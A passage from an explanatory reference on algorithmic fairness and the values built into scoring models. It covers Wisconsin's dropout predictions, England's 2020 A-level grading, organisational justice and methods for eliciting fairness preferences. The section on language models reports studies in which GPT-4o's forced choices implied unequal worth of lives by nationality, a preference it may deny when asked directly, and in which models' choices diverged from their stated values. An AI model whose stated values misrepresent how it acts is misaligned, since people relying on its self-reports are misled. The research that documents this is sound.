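Gaps of the same kind can have different causes. Black and Asian students' shares of places at US universities both differ from parity with white students' shares. The gap between Black and white students stems from a history of discrimination, while the gap that appears to favour Asian students exists despite a history of discrimination against them. A criterion that compares only rates treats both gaps as the same kind of fault.

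Closing a gap can also hurt the people it was meant to help. Lipton and others had earlier used real data on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science to study methods that equalise admission rates for men and women without using applicants' sex. Such a method has to favour applicants who resemble women in other ways, such as by choosing a subfield popular with women. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply, that more of the women than the men choose human-computer interaction over machine learning, and that the programme admits 20% of applicants in human-computer interaction and 40% in machine learning. A method that sees only the subfield can then equalise the rates for men and women only by admitting the same share of applicants in both subfields.

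| Applicants | Number | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in human-computer interaction | 80 | 16 | 24 |
| Men in human-computer interaction | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Women in machine learning | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Men in machine learning | 80 | 32 | 24 |

The programme now admits 30 women and 30 men, instead of 24 and 36. But women have lost two places in machine learning, the field where they are scarcest, and future applicants have a reason to avoid it. The problem comes from requiring equal admission rates without letting the programme consider sex. A programme that could consider sex might also admit 30 of each while keeping all eight women in machine learning.

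Fazelpour and Lipton also reinterpret the impossibility results. A firm controls its own decisions but not the schools and earlier employers that shaped its applicants, so they see its inability to satisfy every criterion as confirmation that no single institution can immediately make an unjust world just. This reading is helpful when injustice caused the difference in base rates, but the criteria conflict just as much when base rates differ for harmless reasons.

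In Anderson's account of non-ideal theory, ideals are hypotheses about how to solve a problem, and people revise them if they fail in practice. The graduate programme could try equal admission rates as one such hypothesis and drop them if they disadvantaged women in machine learning.

### The Wisconsin early-warning system

By 2015 more than half of US public schools had an early-warning system, which uses records to predict which pupils will drop out. Wisconsin ran one from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled their risk of not finishing on time as low, moderate or high. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues examined what happened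 to about 215,000 pupils.

The labels were informative, with about 97% of low-risk pupils graduating on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and under 70% of high-risk pupils. The underlying scores were too low for everyone, but more so for white pupils. In groups where 80% of pupils graduated, white pupils scored around 0.35 and non-white pupils around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have put white pupils ahead of non-white pupils who were equally at risk.

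Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just on either side of the cutoff between high and moderate risk. The system added about 0.03 to each score and gave a high-risk label if the result was below 0.785. A pupil with a score of 0.754 got that label and a pupil with 0.756 did not, although the two were almost identical. Among 1,888 pupils very close to the cutoff, a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the true effect may have been zero.

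The state recommended that schools prioritize high-risk pupils but did not require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* adds that nobody systematically recorded what help schools gave. If the labels had little effect, it may be because schools had little help to offer.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and compared the 11% each model rated most at risk, matching the share the state labelled high risk.

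| Pupils rated most at risk | Individual model | School and district model |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores, in standard deviations below the mean | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Each model selects about 4,400 pupils. If help raises each selected pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it produces about 220 extra graduates whichever model the state uses. The simpler model needs no individual records. It also draws attention to remedies for whole schools, such as smaller classes, and Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this makes it a much more practical way to raise graduation rates. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts.

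The result depends on help working equally well for both sets of pupils. If help instead gets a fixed share of would-be dropouts to graduate, individual targeting would produce about a fifth more graduates, because would-be dropouts make up 39% of the pupils chosen by the individual model and 32% of those chosen by the school model. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that help could also work better for the pupils chosen by the school model, because they are closer to graduating.

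A model based on schools also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. It missed 10% of the test pupils even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The study is good evidence that, in a state as segregated as Wisconsin, individual scores add little to what officials could learn from a list of schools. The study does not show that spending on those schools works, because it compared which pupils each approach would reach, not the results of helping them. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying this finding to places as different as New York City.

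An accurate label can also affect a pupil's standing. Kennise Perry, a former pupil, objected in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that calling children high risk means "you're already labeling them" instead of giving them a chance. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) similarly argues that dropout prediction, however accurate, continues a long history of stigmatising "the dropout". Neither source measures how often such labels do harm. A list of failing schools could also stigmatise their pupils.

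### Procedural and organisational justice

Wisconsin's pupils might also ask who saw their scores and whether they could correct a mistake. Procedural justice concerns how an institution reaches its decisions rather than what those decisions achieve. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the idea that a fair procedure is not arbitrary, which could mean that it is predictable, follows rules set in advance or rests on reasons. Computer models can easily meet these standards and still put some groups at a serious disadvantage. Consistency can itself be a fault, as when a system fines every speeding driver and makes no allowance for someone rushing to see a relative in hospital.

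Psychologists who study workplaces have a broader concept, organisational justice. Jason Colquitt's widely used 2001 measure divides it into four parts.

| Part | What it concerns | What a rejected job applicant might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | The outcome | Did I deserve the job more than the person who got it? |
| Procedural | The process | Did the firm apply its rules consistently, use accurate information and let me challenge the result? |
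| Informational | The explanation | Did the firm tell me honestly and promptly how it decided? |
| Interpersonal | Personal treatment | Did the firm treat me with dignity? |

The fairness criteria described earlier in this reference mostly address the first of these questions. An employer could satisfy separation and still lose an application, refuse to explain its decision and insult the applicant. But researchers usually assess organisational justice by asking people how fair they found their treatment, and a polite explanation might raise the fairness ratings of a worthless test.

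In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) tried to turn organisational justice into indicators that an organisation could monitor. They worked with Kiva, a US nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. An algorithm recommends loans to lenders and so affects which borrowers get money. Nine employees from five departments took part in three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions. The researchers used a three-part version of organisational justice, which combines informational and interpersonal justice into "interactional" justice.

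| Kind of justice | Dilemma | Possible indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Photographs make borrowers seem human, but lenders may favour a smiling face | Features of borrowers and their photographs; amount and quality of information |
| Procedural | Kiva could promote neglected loans or leave the choice to lenders | Features of loans, such as time left to raise money; share of lenders who search for themselves; lenders' opinions of the algorithm |
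| Distributive | Funding figures may not match people's sense of fairness | Risk to lenders compared with benefit to borrowers; feedback on fairness |

One employee compared the problem to a farmers' market that rotates its stalls so every seller gets a turn in the best spot. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans deserve support. Recommending loans similar to those a lender has already funded may keep that lender on the site, which helps borrowers overall, but it hides other borrowers. Each group managed to choose three main indicators, but nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others.

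The study shows that staff can name concerns that a comparison of funding rates would miss. It does not show that the indicators work, because Kiva has not yet used them in the researchers' planned dashboard. No borrowers or lenders took part, so employees had to speak for them. This may explain why the procedural indicators mostly concern lenders' freedom of choice. None records whether borrowers can find out why the algorithm ranked their loan low, or whether they can appeal the ranking.

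### Algorithmic fairness as a category error

Narayanan thinks the field has neglected such matters because it began by asking whether an algorithm is fair. He considers that question effectively a category error, because justice is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the organisation, the people it judges and the society around them. An algorithm's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

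Evidence from Kentucky supports the claim about statistics. After the state introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Megan Stevenson found that this was because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. An auditor who examined only the tool's error rates would have missed the cause.

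Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still have been locking people up for predicted crimes they had not committed. In a survey by Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, people chose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. Their answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify that harm, an objection that would hold even if a tool's error rates were equal across racial groups.

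Narayanan argues that the focus on disparities has led researchers and regulators to neglect validity, the subject of his complaint about hiring software, and the right to an explanation and an appeal. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal led the government to resign in 2021. Appeals need human staff, so they reduce the savings that made automation attractive.

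In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery by cost and efficiency, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where it was offered. Researchers can devise a fairness criterion to support almost any view of how much Amazon should do about this. Narayanan thinks the public has to decide through politics, and that presenting redistribution as a technical correction invites a backlash. The US government's retreat from disparate-impact law suggests that he is right about the backlash. But a minority can lose every vote, so it may also need the courts, where the Black workers at Duke Power won their discrimination case.

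The charge of a category error is too strong if it means that a model's statistics are irrelevant. Engineers test a car's brakes even though safety is a property of the whole car. Narayanan, Fazelpour and Lipton all accept that fairness metrics can serve as diagnostics. Narayanan also lists cases where concern about disparities led to changes. Facebook altered its system for targeting advertisements, although he cites a later outside evaluation as a counterpoint. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening tool after finding that it was biased by gender. UK police changed a risk-assessment tool because of concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan credits these results to public scrutiny and actual or threatened legal action.

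Disparities can also lead investigators to the neglected problems. The low share of Black patients selected for extra health care was a sign that the model measured spending instead of need, which is a failure of validity. Narayanan's criticism is much stronger against companies that treat a good statistic as proof of fairness. Pymetrics, which sells hiring games, described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on equal selection rates.

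In Wisconsin, comparing scores by race showed that non-white pupils ranked lower on the list than white pupils who were equally at risk. The state could have corrected the scores to fix the order, but the pupils' schools would still have needed an effective way to help them.

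## Where values enter a model

Wisconsin's officials made value judgements before their system scored any pupils. They chose to predict who would graduate on time rather than who would gain most from help, and they decided how low a score had to be to count as high risk. Every model that scores people depends on such choices. The table lists seven of them for a hiring screen and for the algorithm that graded England's school-leavers in 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic.

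| Choice | Hiring screen | England's 2020 grades |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Sales, quality of work or length of service | The grade a student would have got in the exam |
| Labels | Sales records or supervisors' ratings | Exam results from earlier years |
| Features | Whether to count gaps in employment | School's past results, students' earlier results, teachers' rankings |
| Cost of errors | Losing a good worker or hiring a bad one | Grading too low or too high |
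| Threshold | Score needed for an interview | Share of students who get each grade |
| Population | Current staff or all applicants | Earlier students at the same school |
| Measure of success | Accurate predictions or better hires | Predictions within one grade of the result |

Some of these choices look purely technical but also require moral judgement. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant for smoking because it has evidence that smokers are less productive on average. One objection is that the employer has failed to treat the applicant as an individual. Binns reports the philosopher Frederick Schauer's reply that an employer who uses a test also generalises, from people's scores to how they will probably work. Replacing the question about smoking with a test may make predictions more accurate, but the employer still needs a moral reason to accept some generalisations and refuse others.

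### England's 2020 exam grades

Most English universities choose students by their A levels, exams taken at about 18. In 2020 the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked schools for the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and for a ranking of the students in each subject. The *Executive summary* of its report on the results explains that teachers tend to be better at ranking students than at predicting their grades. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. The teachers' predictions would have raised the share of A\* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%.

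Ofqual's model therefore relied mainly on the rankings. For each subject at each school, it predicted how many students would get each grade, using the school's past results adjusted for any change in how well its students had done in earlier exams. It then gave out the grades in rank order. If the model predicted two As and six Bs for a class of 20 and the teacher had proposed five As, the students ranked third, fourth and fifth would get Bs, however good their work was.

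Keeping the national distribution of grades stable was a value choice. The education secretary had directed Ofqual to do so as far as possible. In its full report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, Ofqual acknowledged that grading many students too low would do far more harm than grading them too high, because they needed the grades to move on. It still decided against grading generously overall, because inflated grades would be less credible and would disadvantage students from the years before and after who were competing for the same places. Fairness between years is a reasonable concern, but statistics can't determine how to weigh it against the harm to a student whose grade is too low. In Ofqual's consultation, 89% of respondents supported its aims, but only 54% agreed with giving statistical predictions more weight than teachers'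 grades.

Small classes required another judgement, because a school's past results are a poor predictor of how a class of four will do. Ofqual used teachers' grades alone for groups of up to five, combined them with the statistics for larger groups of up to 15, and relied on the statistics for groups above 15. It had simulated several pairs of limits, assuming that teachers were generous to 30% of students.

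| Teachers' grades stand up to | Statistics alone apply above | Rise in grades at A or above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 student | 10 students | 0.43 points |
| 5 students | 15 students | 0.89 points |
| 10 students | 20 students | 1.51 points |

Ofqual chose the middle row to balance sound statistics, limiting grade inflation and treating schools alike. The effects varied by subject. About 70% of schools offering German had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of German grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points from 2019. In maths, where 9% of schools had groups that small, the share rose by 0.8 points. A student's chance of keeping a generous grade therefore depended partly on how many classmates had chosen the subject.

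Ofqual's measure of success also involved a value judgement. Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results and found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual result. This measure counts a prediction that is one grade off as accurate, but a student who needs an A for a university place may lose the place if given a B, while another student may lose nothing from the same error.

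Ofqual also compared demographic and socio-economic groups and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. *Beyond "Fairness"* objects that a check of group fairness would not have questioned the premise of grading students by past results. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) makes a narrower criticism, accepting adjustments for how generously a school's teachers had graded in the past. It considers it unfair, however, to make individual grades follow a school's record so closely when they are meant to reflect individual achievement. The distinction is convincing because correcting for teachers' usual overestimate of, say, half a grade would still allow an exceptional class to get higher grades than earlier classes. The correction would work less well if teachers had been unusually generous in 2020, as Ofqual's figures suggest.

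The Guardian reported that almost 40% of A-level results were lower than the teachers' grades. On 17 August, the authorities decided to award teachers' grades instead (*Awarding qualifications in summer 2020*). The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models* attributes the reversal to "significant inconsistencies" in the results. Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The new rule gave much more weight to the harm of grading someone too low and much less to grade inflation.

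### Individualism and quotas

Researchers have also tried to name the values behind whole criteria of fairness. In 1974 Thorndike, who had proposed selecting people in proportion to the qualified, wrote that "one's value system is deeply involved" in judging whether a test is used fairly, as Hutchinson and Mitchell report. Two years later, the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt distinguished three ethical positions:

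- Unqualified individualism requires an institution to select the people with the best predicted performance, using any information that improves the prediction, including race or sex.
- Qualified individualism also aims for the best predicted performance but forbids the use of race, sex and similar attributes, even if they would improve the prediction.
- Supporters of quotas hold that each group is entitled to a fair share of places.

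The positions lead to different results in the hiring example. The screen passes 56 people from group A, of whom 48 are qualified, and 38 from group B, of whom 24 are qualified. Suppose the firm has only 56 places and knows only each applicant's group and whether they passed.

| Position | Hired from A | Hired from B | Expected number qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified individualism | 56 | 0 | 48 |
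| Qualified individualism | 33 | 23 | 43 |
| Equal quotas | 28 | 28 | 42 |

An unqualified individualist hires nobody from B, because 86% of the successful applicants from A are qualified, compared with only 63% of those from B. Despite its name, the position means rejecting every successful applicant from B because of their group. A qualified individualist cannot tell the 94 successful applicants apart, so has to choose by lot, which gives the averages in the table. A supporter of quotas gives up about one more qualified worker to hire equally from both groups.

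Quotas require a further value judgement about what share of places each group should get. In a report on selection she wrote for the testing organisation ACT, Cole mentions one rule that half of those selected must be women and another that a firm's workforce must have the same mix of groups as the population. If group B made up a fifth of the population, the second rule would give it about 11 of the 56 places.

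US employment law is closest to qualified individualism. It forbids employers from favoring applicants because of race or sex, whether to improve predictions or to fill a quota. But disparate-impact law can require an employer to justify a neutral hiring criterion that produces a large gap between groups.

### Beliefs about the data

Hunter and Schmidt's positions concern what an institution may do with its predictions. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) ask what people believe about the data. They distinguish a "construct space" of people's real attributes from an "observed space" of recorded data and a "decision space" of outcomes. For example, a college that wants determined students may have only applicants' answers to a survey about determination. Since nobody can observe the construct space, a designer must make assumptions about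 it.

Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. Under "What you see is what you get", people who differ in the data differ by nearly the same amount in reality. Under "We're all equal", groups have nearly the same distribution of the real attributes, so large differences between groups in the data reflect bias. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses simpler, exact versions. If Y is the recorded outcome, Y′ the real one and A group membership, the first worldview is Y = Y′ and the second is Y′ ⊥ A, meaning that the real outcome is independent of group membership.

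Each worldview supports a different method. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the data are accurate, treating people with similar data similarly guarantees that people who are really similar get similar decisions. If the groups are equal, treating them alike as groups guarantees non-discrimination, that is, that the process as a whole does not widen the differences between groups. Treating groups alike when they really differ discriminates against the group that performs better.

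In the hiring example, someone who thinks the data are accurate will accept that 60 people from A and 30 from B are qualified, and will expect a good screen to select more people from A. Someone who thinks the groups are equal may conclude that B also has 60 qualified applicants, and that 30 of them were wrongly recorded as unqualified because of bias. If the screen passes those 30 at the same rate as unqualified applicants, it selects only half of B's qualified people, compared with 80% of A's. With 94 places, equal selection rates would give each group 47, which would correct the totals but would not identify the 30 qualified people whose records were wrong.

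At most one of the two worldviews can be true when the recorded base rates differ this much, and both could be false. If the records missed ten qualified people from B, the true figures would be 60 and 40, and the firm would be wrong both to trust its data and to assume that the groups are equal.

Whether a worldview is plausible also depends on the attribute. Friedler and colleagues imagine one college that wants students with high achievement at admission and another that wants students with the greatest innate potential. If one group went to worse schools, the groups could have equal potential but unequal achievement. Even if the data are accurate, they do not show why groups differ. According to *Values in Psychometrics*, people in the early twentieth century treated minorities' lower average scores as proof of inferiority and largely ignored differences in schooling and income.

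Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which groups may really differ but an institution should treat them as equal because the causes were outside people's control. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the arguments for them differ. Better records could refute the claim that two groups perform equally well, but not the claim that an employer should disregard the effects of bad schools.

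Hutchinson and Mitchell consider this analysis similar in spirit to Hunter and Schmidt's, but an employer needs both, because believing that the records are biased or accurate doesn't determine which ethical position to take. An unqualified individualist can believe the records are biased and use group membership to correct them, and someone who believes the records are accurate can support quotas because they think a public service should resemble the public.

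### Inductive risk

Even a person with settled views on all this must decide how strong a prediction has to be before anyone acts on it. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists face the same question whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake inductive risk.

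Petersen and Novick's rule of maximising expected utility applies the same reasoning to selection. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the rule sets the threshold at 0.5. This threshold also produces the fewest errors, so a developer who maximises accuracy has in effect judged both errors equally bad. In the earlier example of calibrated scores of 0.6 and 0.9, it selects 56 people from A and 38 from B, if everyone else is below 0.5. If the firm decides that a bad hire is three times as harmful as a missed good one, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the same model with the same data selects only the people who score 0.9, 48 from A and 4 from B.

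Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. A modeller could likewise give an employer a score of 0.6 and let the employer set the threshold. This is good advice up to a point, because the employer is accountable for its hiring and different employers may reasonably weigh errors differently.

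But the probability itself depends on earlier decisions. Rudner had already pointed out that reporting a probability means accepting that the evidence supports it. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas showed how values also affect the way researchers treat evidence. For example, researchers studying whether a chemical causes cancer in rats have to classify ambiguous tissue samples, and routinely calling them harmless makes the chemical look safer. Similarly, a modeller has to decide whether an employee who left after eight months counts as a failure, and each choice gives a different probability.

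The people who receive a score may not make the value judgements involved in using it. In Wisconsin, officials had already chosen the cutoffs for the risk labels that schools received. Ofqual could have told universities that a student had a 55% chance of a B and a 45% chance of an A, but students needed a single grade. Reporting probabilities leaves the last value judgement to someone else, which helps only if that person has the time, information and authority to make it.

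### Values in language models

A general-purpose language model has no single target comparable to job performance. Its values, meaning consistent patterns in what its answers favour, come from several sources. The training text contains the opinions of the people who wrote it, and developers choose which text to include. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Developers also write instructions for the raters and the model, sometimes as a published constitution.

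*Values in the Wild*, published in 2025 by Saffron Huang and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, examines the values that Claude models express in ordinary use. The researchers sampled 700,000 conversations and kept about 308,000 that involved subjective judgement. They used a Claude model to label the values in the answers and found 3,307 distinct ones. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%. The sample is large and realistic, but values like professionalism reveal little about how a model would divide scarce goods.

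Forced choices test this more directly. In *Utility Engineering*, also from 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and calculated the values that best explained their choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones, although the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. The prompts allowed only the answers "A" and "B", and the answers had no real consequences, so the ratio is weak evidence of how the model would allocate real medical care.

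*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna, compared how models and people solve small problems of dividing goods and money. Suppose Ann's goods are worth 70 to her, Ben's are worth 40 to him, and there is 30 in cash to share. Giving Ben all the cash makes them equal. The models generally failed to use money this way, and their divisions did not match people's preferences. Some did much better when they chose from a list of possible divisions, so a model can recognize a fair division but fail to propose one itself.

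Models' stated values are an unreliable guide to their decisions in other settings too. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen and colleagues tested models on 56 values across 12 countries and 11 social topics. They asked models how much they agreed with each value, and separately had them choose between an action that expressed it and one that went against it. The models' choices matched their stated values imperfectly, and the match varied considerably by model and situation.

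Most of these studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be more consistent. But the newer models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests also behaved differently once the task became realistic, despite the same instruction not to discriminate.

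## How values can be chosen and written down

Changing a model's values requires deciding which values it should have and expressing them in a form it can follow. A hiring model needs numbers, such as a threshold or a penalty for unequal error rates, while a language model can also learn from written principles.

### Disagreement and legitimacy

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that we need a fair way to choose principles for AI, because discovering the true moral theory would not settle the choice. He relies on what Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism, that people hold different but reasonable beliefs about how to live. Even someone who had found the true theory would be unlikely to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. Building that theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who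 reasonably reject it.

People may already agree on some principles for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because these rights reduce harm. If no such consensus exists, one can ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, as in the experiments described earlier, or combine their actual views by voting.

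Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they were converging on five principles, including justice and fairness. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. The consensus on fairness is hard to use because people who agree on the word may disagree about whether it concerns only how a system makes decisions or also who gains and loses from them.

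In practice, people have tried four ways of choosing values, which also produce different kinds of rule.

| Method | Who chooses | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a formula | People who compare possible models or decisions | Numerical weights |
| Surveys | People who rate decisions or criteria | Evidence of what seems fair |
| Voting and deliberation | Participants, under an agreed procedure | A shared rule or list of principles |
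| Law | Legislators and officials | Legal duties |

### Learning a formula from people's choices

Few managers could say exactly how many bad hires they would accept to avoid missing one good one. Metric elicitation infers this number from their choices between possible models. In the hiring example, the screen passes 48 of group A's 60 qualified applicants and 8 of its 40 unqualified ones. Suppose a manager prefers a looser screen that passes 54 qualified applicants and 20 unqualified ones. She is accepting 12 more bad hires for 6 more good ones, so she must think missing a good worker is at least twice as bad as hiring a bad one. If she then rejects a still looser screen that passes 57 and 32, she must think missing a good worker is less than four times as bad. Further comparisons would narrow the range.

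Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, carried out the first user study of the method. Ten people in their twenties compared models for diagnosing cancer, and the researchers estimated the weight *w* in the formula

value = w × TN + (1 − w) × TP,

where TN is the share of all patients whom the model correctly clears and TP is the share whom it correctly diagnoses. To maximise this value, a model should flag everyone whose probability of cancer is at least *w*. The estimates of *w* ranged from 0.36 to 0.03, which means that participants considered a missed cancer between about two and 31 times as bad as a false alarm. The figure of 31 is very rough, because the search only narrowed *w* to a range of about 0.05, and a small change in a weight near zero has a large effect on the ratio.

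For nine of the ten participants, the formula matched at least 87% of their choices in 15 further comparisons. Ali and colleagues had no other method to compare this with, so they could not tell how good the result was. But none of the participants could confidently assign numbers to the two errors when asked directly, which somewhat supports the idea that comparing is easier.

That study did not compare groups. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, had already worked out how to include them. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

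cost = (1 − λ)(a₁ × FNR + a₂ × FPR) + λ(b₁ × FNR gap + b₂ × FPR gap),

where FNR is the false negative rate, FPR is the false positive rate, and the gaps are the differences between the groups' rates. The method first finds how bad each kind of error is (a₁ and a₂), then how bad each gap is (b₁ and b₂), and finally how much the gaps matter compared with the errors (λ).

The answers can commit people to choices they might not expect. Suppose a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ are all 0.5, and the original screen wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in both groups. A new screen would reduce this to 10% in group A and change nothing else. The overall false negative rate would fall from 20% to 13.3%, but the groups' rates would now differ by ten points. The loss is 0.2(1 − λ) for the original screen and 0.167(1 − λ) + 0.05λ for the new one. These are equal when λ is 0.4. Anyone with a higher λ must reject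 the new screen, even if the firm has room for the six extra people from A and nobody in B would lose. This is levelling down, and a manager who arrived at such a λ through other comparisons may not have meant to endorse it.

The formula contains only error rates, so people cannot use it to ask for equal positive predictive values or to object that the labels are biased. It also does not specify who should answer the questions. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest an expert, a group of experts or a whole population of users.

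People also don't always have settled preferences. One developer interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) had asked people how a system should allocate resources, and many changed their priorities as they answered. Someone might first want resources nearby, then wonder whether poverty elsewhere should count for more. These changes may reflect better thinking, but they mean that the result depends on when the questions stop.

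In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) used similar comparisons to design an algorithm for a working service. They spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Staff, charities, volunteers and donors each built a model of their own priorities by choosing between pairs of possible recipients, and could also write rules that gave points for factors such as distance and poverty. When a donation arrives, every person's model ranks the charities, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. If there are *m* charities, each ranking gives *m* − 1 points to the first, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero.

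Nearly all the participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they proposed giving 46% of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. An invented example with 100 votes and three charities shows how this weighted voting works.

| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
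| Staff | 46 | Nearby | Middling | Distant |
| Charities | 24 | Distant | Middling | Nearby |
| Volunteers | 19 | Middling | Nearby | Distant |
| Donors | 11 | Distant | Middling | Nearby |

The middling charity wins with 119 points, against 111 for the nearby one and 70 for the distant one, although only the volunteers put it first. The rule favours options that most people find acceptable.

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Staff had given the least-served half of the charities about 5% of the donations, and the algorithm gave them about 20%. It also chose charities in poorer areas and shortened the typical journey from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The test was a simulation, so it does not show how the charities and drivers would have responded.

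The people who eat the food took no part. The researchers thought these people knew too little about how the service worked, and the nonprofit did not have their contact details, so the charities' staff spoke for them. The method of asking also affected the answers. One employee of the nonprofit gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote a general rule, but more to travel time when she compared particular charities. She kept the model based on her comparisons because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. Someone who cares about equity could argue that she should have kept the general rule.

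### Surveys of perceived fairness

A developer could instead ask the public which decisions seem fair. Ahnert, Smirnov and colleagues (2021), in *The Fair Ceptron*, showed fictional rankings of university applicants to 136 volunteers. The volunteers mainly preferred rankings that put better-qualified applicants higher. When a ranking departed far from that order, they accepted it more readily if it favoured women than if it favoured men. The sample was not representative, and the researchers present the results only as an illustration.

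In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) used a model that rates borrowers to explain eight fairness criteria to 18 people with no background in AI, then asked which they preferred. Nobody put independence first, and only one person chose separation. Seven chose conditional statistical parity, with savings and employment among the legitimate grounds for comparison. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose treating similar people similarly; both counts include two people who ranked these criteria equally. One participant objected to conditional statistical parity because age affects people's credit history and employment, so comparing people with the same records could hide unfairness to the young.

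People's own results can influence their judgement of a model's fairness more than its treatment of groups does. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 579 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, that an algorithm would decide whether they qualified for better-paid work. Some saw nearly equal error rates for every group, while others saw large differences, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The researchers then randomly told each worker that they had passed or failed.

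Workers who failed rated the process 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed. Unequal error rates lowered the rating by only 0.41 points. A confident worker could reasonably take a fail as evidence that the algorithm was inaccurate, but the result also affected the ratings of workers who had expected to fail. Developers who survey people after a decision may therefore learn mostly who benefited from it. Asking people before they know their result would reduce this problem, though many could still guess which rule would help them.

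The answers also may not apply everywhere. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies and found that nearly all the evidence came from Western democracies, with 23 of the studies done in the United States.

Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, nevertheless argue that a fair system must both meet formal criteria and seem fair to the people it judges. The second condition is a useful warning, because a system that seems unfair may lack a proper explanation or a way to appeal. It is less convincing as a strict requirement, because rejected applicants could condemn a fair system because they lost, and people long treated badly may accept an unfair one. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may come to expect little.

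### Voting and deliberation

Voting gives people a decision instead of a rating, but a vote may have no clear winner. Suppose three equal groups rank the criteria as follows:

- Group 1: independence, separation, sufficiency
- Group 2: separation, sufficiency, independence
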